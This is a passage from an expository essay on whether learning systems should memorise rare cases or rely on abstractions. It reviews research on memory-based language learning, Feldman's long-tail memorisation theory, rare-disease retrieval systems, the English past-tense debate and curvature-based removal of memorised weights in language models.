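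The calculation is much less certain for a case that nobody has recorded. If a million recorded approaches include no sinkhole, the company can infer from the rule of three only that sinkholes probably occur in fewer than three approaches per million. If the car always drives in and each sinkhole does $1 million of harm, the expected cost over a million approaches could be as high as $3 million, six times that of the officer. The true figure is probably far lower, but the company can't tell that from the recordings. It would learn more from the highway authority's records of how often roads collapse.

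## Does remembering individual cases help with new ones?

Ten recordings of police officers at green lights are useful to a driving company only if they help its cars with other officers. The traditional view in machine learning was that a model would do better on new cases if it ignored odd examples and kept to the general pattern, because an odd example was probably an error or a one-off.

Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel (1999), in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, tested that advice on four tasks:

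- how to pronounce a letter, given the three letters on either side of it;
- whether a word is a noun, a verb or something else, as with the three uses of "can" in "they can can a can";
- whether a phrase goes with the verb or the noun before it ("he eats pizza with a fork" or "he eats pizza with anchovies");
- where simple noun phrases begin and end.

The main program stored every training example, from about 24,000 in the phrase task to more than a million in the word-class task. To label a new case, it found the most similar stored example and copied its label. It measured similarity by counting matching features and gave more weight to features that predicted the labels well across the training data.

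### Deleting the exceptions

Daelemans and colleagues then deleted between 1 and 50 per cent of the stored examples, starting with the most exceptional. They used two measures of how exceptional an example was. The first compared its similarity to examples with the same label against its similarity to examples with different labels. The second was how often its label was correct for the cases it was closest to.

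Deleting exceptions never improved accuracy. In the pronunciation and word-class tasks, deleting even the most exceptional 1 per cent of examples significantly reduced accuracy, whether the examples deleted were the least typical or the worst guides to their neighbours. In the phrase task, the reduction became significant at 5 or 10 per cent. In the noun-phrase task, deleting the 30 per cent that were the worst guides to their neighbours did no significant harm, but deleting just the least typical 1 per cent did.

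Deleting the most typical examples usually did less damage than deleting the same share of the least typical, but in the pronunciation task it did more damage when the share was large. The experiments show that exceptions are worth keeping, but not that they are always more useful than ordinary examples.

Daelemans and colleagues also compared the program with two decision trees, which apply a series of tests to each case and give the same label to all cases with the same results. One of them, C5.0, also prunes branches that seem to rest on too few examples. The table shows accuracy on new cases.

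| Task | Every example stored | Tree without pruning | Tree with pruning (C5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 93.5% | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| Word class | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Phrase attachment | 83.5% | 78.3% | 80.9% |
| Noun phrases | 98.1% | 97.3% | ran out of memory |

C5.0 scored slightly higher on word classes but lower on the other two tasks it completed. Turning off its pruning raised its pronunciation score to 93.3 per cent, so most of its disadvantage there came from discarding rare examples. In the phrase task, turning off pruning made no difference. Daelemans and colleagues blame the tree's structure. Once a tree has sorted a case by one word, it can no longer use a stored example that differs in that word, however similar the rest is.

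The researchers think exceptions are useful in language because they come in small groups. For 36 per cent of the pronunciation examples, the most similar other example had a different label. If a program averages over many neighbouring examples, the rest will therefore often outweigh the one that is relevant. When the phrase program took a vote among its five nearest examples instead of copying the label of the nearest, its accuracy fell from 83.5 to 75.7 per cent.

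The stored examples included plenty of errors. Experts who saw only the four main words of a phrase example agreed with its official label 88 per cent of the time. But neither measure of exceptionality could separate the errors from the useful exceptions, so it was safest to keep every example. Keeping them all made the program slow. It took 40 minutes to label one set of pronunciation tests, compared with nine seconds for the unpruned tree.

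Ten years later, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), gave similar advice about text from the web in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They warned against throwing away rare events, because much of the web consists of events that are individually rare but collectively common. They also doubted that language will ever have equations as neat as those of physics, and pointed out that even an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages.

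### Why an example seen once can matter

Modern neural networks also memorise exceptional cases. They often fit nearly all their training data, including mislabelled images and images with nothing recognisable in them, and still do well on new cases. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why memorisation may be the best policy when the data have a long tail of rare cases.

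Feldman's theory treats a category such as "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species photographed in foliage or another against the sky. A few are common and a great many are rare. Feldman assumes that a learner can't reliably label examples from a subpopulation until it has seen at least one of them, after which it will usually label the rest correctly.

In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. One that makes up about one in n of all cases will probably appear again soon, so remembering its example will help, but one that makes up one in n² will almost never reappear. The learner has seen one example of each, so it can't tell the two kinds apart.

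Suppose a program learns from 1,000 photographs. Half of all photographs belong to 500 uncommon kinds, each making up one in 1,000 photographs. The other half belong to 500,000 freak kinds, each making up one in a million. The training set will typically include about 184 photographs that are the only example of an uncommon kind, and about 500 that are the only example of a freak kind. Remembering the 184 will help with 18.4 per cent of future photographs, while remembering the 500 will help with only 0.05 per cent. But since the program can't tell which are which, it has to remember all 684 to get the full benefit of the 184.

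Feldman's bound puts a price on failing to do so:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong.

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E means the average over all of them, then

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n − 1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n − 1)].

The chance that a subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n − 1), and τ is the average of the frequencies weighted by that chance. For the 684 photographs, τ is about 0.027 per cent. A program that ignored these photographs and guessed between two labels would get about 342 of them wrong. This would add 342 × 0.027, or about 9 percentage points, to its error on new photographs.

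Feldman's example has 50,000 subpopulations with Zipf-like frequencies (s = 1) and 50,000 training examples. About 17 per cent of the training examples, or 8,500, are the only one from their subpopulation. If there are ten labels, a learner that guesses on those examples will get about 7,650 wrong. Each mistake adds τ, or about 0.47/50,000, to its error, for a total of about 7 percentage points. Even the best learner has an error of about 15 per cent, because it must guess on subpopulations it has never seen (the missing mass).

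Forgetting individual cases adds almost no error if no subpopulation has a frequency near one in n. Koopman's fleet, which faces 100,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, is an example. Remembering every kind seen in a billion miles would prevent only 1 per cent of future surprises.

Similarly, if the label on an example seen only once may be wrong, the learner should still remember it when it is more likely to be right than any alternative. Failing to remember it adds error in proportion to the gap between its probability of being right and that of the best alternative. For example, if the label is 80 per cent likely to be right and the best alternative 15 per cent, the added error is 65 per cent of what it would be with a certain label. If many similar examples contradict the label, remembering it is useless or harmful.

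The bound counts the examples a learner gets wrong, regardless of how it gets the others right. A program with a good concept of a police officer might correctly label the only picture in its training data of an officer in a raincoat, even if it had been trained without that picture. It would then incur no penalty for the picture, despite not having memorised it. In Feldman's theory, memorisation is necessary for cases whose labels the learner can't work out from the rest of its data. A learner with better abstractions would have fewer of those cases, so the theory is not an argument against abstraction.

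### What networks gain from memorising

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They define the memorisation of an example as the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on data that includes it, minus the probability after training on the same data without it. Measuring this directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs.

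Feldman and Zhang found a method that needed less computation. For CIFAR-100, they trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the images. About 2,800 of the networks had seen any given image and about 1,200 had not, so they could compare how often each group labelled it correctly. They also used these networks to estimate the influence of each training image on each test image. If networks that had trained on one odd picture of a bee did better on a particular new picture of a bee than networks that had not, the odd picture had probably helped. For the much larger ImageNet, they trained 2,000 networks.

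About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them cut accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images cut it by about 2.6. The gap is small but surprising, because the memorised images included mislabelled ones and oddities of no apparent use. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most random images are easy and add nothing the network couldn't learn from the rest.

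The influence scores are stronger evidence. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image had a large effect on a test image of the same class. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended heavily on only one training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2 per cent of the data, overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. On the 888 test images it fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent, which accounts for nearly all the overall loss.

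Feldman's theory predicts this, but the benefit was narrow. Remembering an odd image typically helped with only one or two test images that looked like it. Some of the benefit also came from how people had collected the photographs. The pairs of training and test images with the largest influence, above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or pictures from the same set. More than 80 per cent of the pairs were below that level, and most of those were separate photographs that looked alike.

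If memorisation helps mainly with rare groups, preventing it should hurt those groups most. Differentially private training prevents memorisation by limiting how much any one example can affect the finished network, so that nobody can recover personal details from it. Feldman cites experiments in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers. The extra mistakes were mostly on unusual examples, and other researchers found larger losses for poorly represented groups. A hospital that uses private training to protect patients' privacy could therefore make its system worse for patients with unusual conditions.

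### When the right memory doesn't look similar

A stored case helps only if a similar case comes up and the learner's features make the two look similar. In the phrase task, only 5 per cent of the test examples exactly matched a stored example. In 62 per cent, even the closest stored example differed in two of the four words. In all four tasks, accuracy fell as the distance to the nearest stored example grew.

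Suppose the program has stored the two sentences about pizza and is now given "he eats pizza with olives". The new sentence shares three of its four main words with each stored sentence, so the program can't tell from the overlap whether to treat the olives like the anchovies or like the fork. An extra feature recording whether the last word is a food would let it choose correctly, but it would then be relying on an abstraction to find the right memory.

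The officer at the green light is a harder case, because the most similar recordings may show the wrong action. An officer in the road changes only a small part of the scene, so if the program compares whole pictures, the closest match will probably be the same junction on another day, with a green light, no officer and a driver who went straight through. To find one of its ten recordings of officers instead, the program needs features that give a person in uniform more weight than the buildings and the sky. Ten recordings are very few to learn this from, though the program might learn to recognise uniforms from other scenes.

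In a neural network, features and memories are hard to separate. Feldman and Zhang tried to save computing time by training one network on all of CIFAR-100, freezing the features it had learned, and retraining only its last layer on different subsets of the images. This method would still have revealed the memorised images if the last layer stored the memories. They found only 38, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen features already placed most odd images close to others of their class, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training had little effect on whether the network classified it correctly.

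### Combining memories

Matching a new case against whole remembered cases doesn't help when its parts are familiar but their combination is new. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* shows under what conditions a learner can memorise the parts separately and combine them.

For the linear models that its proof covers, the idea is like working out a restaurant's prices from old bills that list the dishes but give only the total. Common dishes appear on enough bills to determine their prices. If an unusual dish appears once, and everything else on that bill is common, subtracting the known prices gives its price exactly. A new waiter could then charge correctly for two unusual dishes that no one had ordered together. But if the two dishes had appeared only on the same bill, the waiter would know only what they cost together.

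The proof therefore requires most bills to contain no more than one unusual dish. It assumes that each bill has few dishes, that customers choose them independently, and that popularity falls off fast enough, with a Zipf exponent above 1. If the totals contain random errors, the proof requires an exponent above 2. The estimated price of a dish seen once is then off by about as much as the total on its bill, and these errors add up when a new bill includes several such dishes. In simulations with an exponent of 1, rare features appeared together too often and the errors grew.

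The paper also tests neural networks on adding three handwritten digits. High digits were rare in training, and every test included a 9, usually in a combination the network had not seen. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well, while a network that took in all three images at once did much worse.

In a further test, the researchers took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and showed each one only once in training. Each test example contained two of these characters. The three networks that processed images separately had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. If the loss is squared error, as in the paper's theory, their sums were typically off by about 0.4. A strong penalty on large connection weights, which kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely,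 made these losses 5 to 16 times higher. The network that processed all three images together had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, so memorising the characters helped it little.

The Omniglot test reused the exact images from training, so a network could pass it without being able to recognise the same character in someone else's handwriting. The researchers had also built the successful networks to treat each example as three separate images, and no one can divide a street scene so neatly in advance. In effect, this design gave the networks the abstraction (read each part, then combine them), and they used memory to look up the values of the rare parts.

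Memorising parts can also spread mistakes. If one Omniglot character had the wrong value in training, every sum that included it would be wrong. The paper describes this risk and a second one, that memorisation can hurt when a rare feature happens to occur alongside something irrelevant. For example, a program whose only recording of a sinkhole was made in fog might learn to stop for fog.

### Looking cases up when they are needed

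A system can also store its cases and search them when a new one comes in, as Daelemans and colleagues' program did. Diagnosing rare diseases is a natural use for this. Each disease affects fewer than one person in 2,000, but there are more than 7,000 of them, and together they affect over 300 million people. Patients often wait more than five years for a diagnosis. A doctor may never have seen a particular disease, but someone has often published a report of a patient with it.

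*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system built around a language model. Given a patient's symptoms, genetic data or both, it searches for similar patients, research papers and clinical guidelines, and drafts a list of possible diagnoses. It then searches for evidence for or against each one. If none holds up, it looks for more evidence. The doctor gets a ranked list, with links to the sources behind each step of the reasoning.

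The table shows how often the first diagnosis on the list was correct.

| Test | DeepRare | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only, average across test collections | 57.2% | 33.4% (best language model on its own) |
| Symptoms only, 163 cases from a Shanghai hospital | 64.4% | 54.6% (average of five experienced doctors) |
| Symptoms and genetic data, 168 cases from the same hospital | 69.1% | 55.9% (Exomiser, an established diagnostic tool) |

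The doctors could use search engines and reference books but not AI. They worked from a list of standard symptom terms and never met the patients, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they do in a clinic.

DeepRare's results depended heavily on where the cases came from. Its first answer was correct for 78 per cent of cases in one small collection from research papers, but for only 29 per cent of cases from a Boston hospital's records. Zhao and colleagues say that published cases tend to be typical and well documented. A system that searches the literature might also find the report that a test case came from, unless something prevents it. The hospital cases are therefore a better guide to how useful DeepRare would be in practice.

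Zhao and colleagues looked separately at diseases with ten or fewer test cases. For 31.8 per cent of these diseases, DeepRare ranked the right diagnosis first more than 80 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a language model used on its own, did so for 26.6 per cent. That is a modest advantage for diseases where one might expect retrieval to help most. But a disease with few test cases isn't necessarily one of the rarest, and a score based on one or two patients is mostly luck.

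These comparisons also can't show how much the retrieved cases contributed, because DeepRare uses more than 40 tools and repeatedly checks its own answers. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) provides slightly more direct evidence from a similar system, Deep-DxSearch. Its developers attribute its large gains on rare diseases to looking up confirmed cases that match the patient. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on example cases, often made it worse on unfamiliar groups of patients. They suspect the fine-tuned model had memorised particular links between symptoms and diseases. Deep-DxSearch instead learned by trial and error how to search and when to stop, a skill it can apply to diseases it was not trained on.

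It is unclear how well language models do this task without such help. Zhao and colleagues found that the models beat two traditional diagnostic programs. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, reached the opposite conclusion. The choice of traditional tools and test cases may explain the disagreement. The models Zhao and colleagues tested are also well behind today's best, which may need less help from retrieval or make better use of it.

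Links to sources make a diagnosis easier to check. Ten specialists reviewed 180 of DeepRare's cases and gave it an average score of 95.4 per cent, which *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes as a measure of reference accuracy. This is different from the share of correct diagnoses, because a system can cite a real and relevant report and still be wrong about the patient.

Retrieval has the same problem as the phrase program, because it has to recognise which old cases are similar. One record may describe a child who can't climb stairs, and another a man who struggles to get out of a chair. Both can be signs of weakness in the muscles around the hips, but a search that compares only the words may miss the connection. DeepRare can use the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary in which experts have given such signs shared names. This handwritten abstraction makes individual cases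 easier to find.

Researchers discover about 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year. DeepRare can use a report of a new disease without retraining once the report is in the sources it searches, but for the first patient with that disease there is no earlier case to find.

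## Can one learner hold both a rule and its exceptions?

Marcus and Pinker explained the English past tense with two mechanisms, memory for irregular forms like "went" and a rule for the rest. Psychologists and linguists have argued since 1986 about whether a single mechanism could produce both. The past tense is a convenient test case because it has one dominant rule and a manageable number of exceptions, with 218 irregular verbs in one standard list of 4,253.

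### One network for every verb

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) describes a network that turned the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. It had 460 input units, each standing for a sequence of three sound features, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type. Another 460 output units represented the past tense in the same way, and every input unit was connected to every output unit.

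Training changed only the strengths of these connections and the thresholds at which output units turned on. It strengthened an output unit's connections from the active inputs if the unit was off when it should have been on, and weakened them if the unit was on when it should have been off. The network contained no explicit rule to add "-ed". Rumelhart and McClelland compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

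Young children often say "came" and "went" correctly at first, then start saying "comed" and "goed", and later recover. The change is gradual, and a child may use the right and wrong forms in the same conversation. Rumelhart and McClelland's network went through similar stages. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it did well. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular. For about the next 20 passes through the data, the network favoured forms like "gived" over "gave". By the end of training, it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

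It also produced some correct irregular forms for verbs it had never seen, including "wept" and "clung". It had more trouble with new regular verbs. Its strong candidates included the correct form for 60 of 72, but for some of these it also had a wrong candidate, such as "membled" for "mailed". For six others, including "jump", it had no strong candidate.

### A rule plus a memory

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, counted 24 of those 72 verbs as failures because the network had either a wrong candidate or none. They argued that it had no way to represent "any verb stem". A speaker who knows the rule can add -ed to a stem whatever it sounds like, but the network could respond only to the sounds it had learned from. Marcus later made a similar criticism of networks that could copy even numbers but not odd ones.

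They also objected that the childlike dip came from the training schedule, which jumped from ten mostly irregular verbs to 420 mostly regular ones. The mix of regular and irregular verbs that children hear stays about the same.

Their own account was the split between memory and rule that Pinker later defended with Marcus. The rule works like a default in Reiter's logic, applying unless memory supplies another form. This would explain why rare irregular forms sound odd while rare regular ones don't. "Last night I forwent the pleasure of grading student papers" is hard to accept, even though "forgo" is fine, because few people have heard "forwent" often enough for it to sound familiar.

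It would also explain which irregular verbs survive. The ten most common verbs in English are all irregular, and many of the less common ones belong to families such as "cling", "sling" and "sting", which are easier to remember together. But verbs that rhyme can still form the past tense differently. "Spring" becomes "sprang", "string" becomes "strung" and "bring" becomes "brought".

A child still has to work out which pattern is the default, and Pinker and Prince suggest how. "Sleep" and "slept" fit a pattern for verbs ending in -eep, but "peeped", "seeped" and "beeped" break it by taking -ed. Verbs that sound nothing like them take -ed too. "Mended" likewise breaks the pattern of "bend" and "bent". Since -ed keeps turning up among the exceptions to other patterns, the child can infer that it applies everywhere else.

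Pinker and Prince also sketched a simple rule learner that would go through a phase of saying "speaked". It would strengthen each candidate rule whenever a verb fitted it, so -ed would eventually overtake the change from "speak" to "spoke". Overregularisation errors like this are therefore poor evidence for either side. McClelland and Patterson later argued that a rule would be learned suddenly and apply regardless of a verb's sound and meaning, whereas real learning is gradual and sensitive to both. Rules that gain strength gradually, as in the sketch, can explain the slow learning, but the sensitivity to sound and meaning is harder to explain with a single rule that covers every stem.

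Seidenberg and Plaut looked back on the debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had "won", but they thought the network's core ideas had spread widely through the study of language.

### Modern networks and invented verbs

Much of the 1988 criticism was about the network's poor performance, and that part is now out of date. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a more modern network that reads a verb one sound at a time and writes its past tense the same way. They trained it on about 80 per cent of a list of 4,039 verbs and kept the rest for development and testing.

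| Verbs | Modern network | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, in training | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Irregular, in training | 97.6% | 0% |
| Regular, new | 98.9% | 100% |
| Irregular, new | 28.6% | 0% |

The network learned nearly all the exceptions without losing the rule. The comparison is a little unfair to the two-part account, because the rule learner had no separate memory for irregular verbs. With that memory, it could also have got the ones it was trained on right.

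We should want the network to score low on new irregular verbs, since a person who had never heard the past tense of "throw" would probably say "throwed". The network made the same kind of mistake. Most of the new irregular verbs it got right, such as "retell" and "withdraw", were related to verbs it had been trained on.

During training, the network switched back and forth between "clinged" and "clung" before settling on "clung", even though its mix of verbs never changed. Children also waver over individual verbs. Kirov and Cotterell did not find one large dip affecting all the irregular verbs, however, so this is only part of the pattern that Rumelhart and McClelland had wanted to explain. (Sabatelli's network did show a clear dip, but on a much simpler task.)

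Kirov and Cotterell also reported that the network's probabilities for invented verbs matched people's answers slightly better than the rule learner's scores did. In *Are we there yet?* (2019), Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater trained the same kind of network 20 times from different random starting points. Every run learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the runs gave different answers for invented ones. The correlation between a run's answers and people's choices ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's figures were near the top of those ranges.

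Perhaps each run should count as one speaker, since people also disagree with one another. Corkery and colleagues tested this by pooling the answers of 50 networks. The pooled answers followed the broad human trends, but the older rule-based model matched human answers better on six of eight measures. That model had many rules of varying generality, each with a confidence score, so its success doesn't support a single rule that ignores sound.

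Stopping training early brought the networks' guesses about invented verbs closer to people's. After ten passes through the data, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.50, but accuracy on real irregular verbs averaged 6.5 per cent. Learning the exceptions thoroughly seems to have made these networks' guesses about new verbs less like people's.

This doesn't affect Kirov and Cotterell's main result, that one network can learn both the rule and its exceptions. But the invented verbs, such as "spling" and "dize", were meant to sound like ordinary English. Corkery and colleagues suggest a stricter test with words less like real ones, similar to "outgorbacheved". That test would be more informative about outliers.

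### Rules or analogies in language models

A system can behave as if it follows a rule without having one. If nearly every -ish adjective a learner knows forms its noun with -ness, the learner will say "selfishness" whether it applies a rule or copies similar words. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore also examines adjectives ending in -ive and -ous. These sometimes take -ity ("sensitivity") and sometimes -ness, so applying a rule and copying similar words can give different answers.

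Researchers gave GPT-J, an open language model, 200 invented adjectives and recorded which noun ending it assigned a higher probability for each. They compared its choices with those of two simpler programs that had learned from words in GPT-J's training text. One program formed rules and applied the most reliable rule that matched the adjective. The other stored every word and chose the ending whose examples had the greatest total similarity to the adjective.

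Both programs matched GPT-J equally well on adjectives ending in -able and -ish. On -ous, the best analogy program agreed with GPT-J 70.3 per cent of the time and the best rule program 65.7 per cent. On -ive, the figures were 68.8 and 66.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the invented word "pepulative", for example, the rule program predicted -ity, the usual ending after -tive, while GPT-J predicted -ness, apparently because "manipulativeness" appeared 1,544 times in its training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

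GPT-J was also more confident about nouns that were common in its training data than about rare ones, even for endings such as -less that almost always take -ness. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that it doesn't use rules for any of these endings, but I think that goes too far.

 

A learner could memorise the nouns it has seen and still use a rule for new ones. Common nouns would then get extra support from memory. Only the invented words test for a rule directly, and the two programs could not be distinguished by their results on those words with regular endings.

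The comparison with people is more worrying for rare cases. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers to choose between the same pairs of nouns. The analogy program that counted each known word once matched people best, at 76 per cent on -ive and 64 per cent on -ous. GPT-J matched them at 63 and 50 per cent, and the newer GPT-4 at only 44 and 40 per cent. People seem to go by how many different words support a pattern, whereas the language models' choices depended on how often each word appeared, so one common word could outweigh many rare ones. Both models are far behind today's best, so the size of the gap may have changed.

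### When a rule with exceptions is worth having

One way to judge a rule is by how much it shortens the description of the data. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a rule gets all but 20 right. Listing every answer takes 1,000 bits. With the rule, we only have to say which 20 cases are exceptions, which takes

log₂ (number of ways to choose 20 cases from 1,000) ≈ 138 bits.

Picking out one case from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so listing 20 exceptions would take about 200. The order of the list doesn't matter, which removes about 61 bits, and stating how many exceptions there are adds about 10, for a total of about 150. Stating the rule and its exceptions is therefore shorter than recording all 1,000 cases at one bit each if the rule takes less than about 850 bits, or roughly 100 characters of plain text.

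The saving shrinks as exceptions accumulate. Naming 100 exceptions takes about 464 bits, naming 300 takes about 876, and with 500 the saving almost disappears. Verbs take more bits than yes-or-no cases because the list has to include each irregular form as well as its verb.

A rule also gives an answer for case 1,001, which a list of 1,000 answers does not. If new cases resemble the old ones, that answer will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but the list of exceptions won't help with the other 2 per cent.

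The linguist Charles Yang proposed a stricter limit, the tolerance principle, which Kirov and Cotterell mention as one account of when a rule extends to new words. It says that learners will adopt a rule covering N words only if it has no more than about

N / ln N

exceptions. That allows about 22 exceptions among 100 words and 145 among 1,000.

The limit comes from comparing search times. Suppose a speaker checks a list of exceptions before applying the rule. The speaker then has to search the whole list before producing any regular word. Without a rule, the speaker could store all N words in order of frequency. If the frequencies are Zipf-like with s = 1, finding a word takes about N/ln N steps on average. The rule is faster only if there are fewer exceptions than about N/ln N.

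The two criteria can conflict. With 145 exceptions among 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a rule still saves about 400 bits, minus the bits needed to state it, but Yang predicts that learners will abandon the rule at about that number of exceptions. His limit also gets proportionally stricter as vocabulary grows, falling from 22 per cent of 100 words to 14 per cent of 1,000.

The counts from Hofmann and colleagues allow a rough check:

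| Adjective ending | Nouns in -ity | Nouns in -ness | Exceptions allowed | Rule expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 | 1,034 | 1,288 | Yes, -ity |
| -ish | 0 | 1,502 | 205 | Yes, -ness |
| -ive | 4,508 | 2,438 | 785 | No |
| -ous | 1,372 | 2,450 | 463 | No |

This fits people's choices. They preferred -ity for every invented -able word and -ness for every invented -ish word, but were much less predictable on the other two endings. However, this only weakly supports the exact formula, because a simple limit of 20 per cent exceptions would sort the four endings the same way. The training text also contains far more words than any person knows.

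The past tense is a harder test of the formula. Of the 4,253 verbs in the standard list, 218 are irregular, which is below the limit of 509. But 84 of Rumelhart and McClelland's 420 common verbs are irregular, and the limit for 420 is about 70. According to the formula, a child who knew only those verbs shouldn't yet have the -ed rule. If children with vocabularies like that already say "goed", the formula is wrong or needs a different way of counting the words they know.

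### Working out the rule when it is needed

A learner may not need to store a rule at all. Van den Bosch and Daelemans (2013) argue this in *Implicit Schemata and Categories in Memory-based Language Processing* about the kind of program that Daelemans and colleagues had tested earlier. The program stores individual examples and builds a small, temporary model from them whenever it has to answer a question.

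Suppose the program has to pronounce the "i" in "bid". It looks for the most similar examples in memory and finds "lid", "kid", "did", "hid", "mid" and "aid". Five have the short vowel and one doesn't, so it chooses the short vowel. It then discards the temporary model it built from these examples. The rule about short vowels exists only in the pattern of the program's answers, though someone watching might think the program had stored it.

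Exceptions need no special treatment in this scheme. If "aid" comes up again, the program finds the exact match and copies its pronunciation. Engineers can add or remove an example at any time without retraining, which is useful when a new exception turns up.

The method can work even when many exceptions are close to regular cases. In a task on Dutch diminutives (words like "kitty" or "booklet"), 9.1 per cent of the stored examples had a nearest neighbour with a different answer, but the program got 2.4 per cent of new cases wrong. For German plurals, 15.3 per cent of the stored examples had such a neighbour, and the program got 6.0 per cent of new cases wrong. It did worse at deciding which word a phrase belongs to, with 16.5 per cent of examples having such a neighbour and 19.3 per cent of new cases wrong.

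Van den Bosch and Daelemans could delete 90 per cent of the Dutch examples at random without significant harm, whereas the earlier finding was that deleting even a few exceptional examples can hurt. The results probably differ because random deletion thins out ordinary and unusual cases alike, while deleting only the unusual ones biases the memory towards the common pattern.

People may sort things into categories in a similar way. Van den Bosch and Daelemans point to psychological models that store individual examples and fit people's choices well, including their mistakes. If people do work this way, good performance on new cases doesn't prove that they have stored a general rule. But the program still needs some abstraction to decide which examples count as similar, as it did with the pizza and the olives. For the "i" in "bid", "hip" is a better guide than "bed".

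### Where a network keeps what it has memorised

Kirov and Cotterell could not tell whether their network used one process for all verbs or had developed separate ones. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a division in larger networks by removing parts of their weights and measuring which abilities declined.

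They chose the parts using curvature, which measures how sharply a network's error rises when its weights shift slightly in a particular direction. A direction that many inputs depend on has high average curvature across a large body of text, while one that matters for only a single memorised passage may have very little, even if its curvature for that passage is high. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore damage memorised passages more than general abilities.

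Merullo and colleagues did this in three layers of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Before the change, the model could continue nearly all of a set of memorised training passages word for word, but afterwards it could continue only 3.4 per cent. The table shows how much of its original performance it kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
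| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering questions with the source provided | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

This is good evidence that the model's recall of memorised text depends on different weights from much of its reasoning. One of the reasoning tasks used an invented language whose rules appeared in the question, so the model couldn't have relied on remembered answers.

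Arithmetic doesn't fit a simple division between rules and memories. Addition follows a rule, yet altering the model harmed addition more than fact recall. In one problem, the altered model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate with specialised weights that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which.

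Removing low-curvature weights reduced the model's accuracy most on rare facts. Its accuracy at naming company chief executives fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on countries' largest cities changed little. The method is therefore a poor way to clean up a model that must handle unusual cases.

Removing low-curvature weights worked much better when the memorised material was wrong. Merullo and colleagues trained an image network with random labels on 10 per cent of its pictures. The network initially gave the wrong label it had memorised for 81.6 per cent of those pictures and the true one for 10.5 per cent. After they removed low-curvature weights from two layers, it gave the memorised label for 3.5 per cent and the true one for 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network had evidently learned the general pattern as well as the false exceptions,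 and the false exceptions had been preventing it from applying the pattern to some pictures.

Curvature can't identify every memorised example, though. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied networks that generate images, using a measure based on changes to the input rather than the weights. It found that this measure could be used to detect when a network had started memorising, but not to determine how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

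Merullo and colleagues also didn't test genuine exceptions to a rule, such as irregular verbs. A random label on a picture has nothing in common with other random labels, whereas "clung" shares a pattern with "slung" and "stung". A network might store "clung" partly in weights it uses for every verb with that pattern, in which case removing the weights specific to "clung" would not erase it completely.

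## Do current language models carry abstractions over to unfamiliar cases?

OLMo-2 and the models in the invented-word tests are much less capable than today's best models. In 2026 the strongest models solved famous open problems in mathematics, while other models released that year often made counting mistakes with pictures such as one of a rabbit with four ears.

A model gives evidence of having an abstraction when it succeeds on cases it couldn't answer by matching them to similar training examples. Its answers should also depend on the relevant details. For example, its answer to a word problem should stay the same when someone changes the names, but its count of a dog's legs should change when someone adds a leg to the picture.

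Both tests leave room for doubt. Companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely be sure that a case is new to a model. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model may have the right concept but not use it, or may use it but make a mistake in a long calculation.

### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

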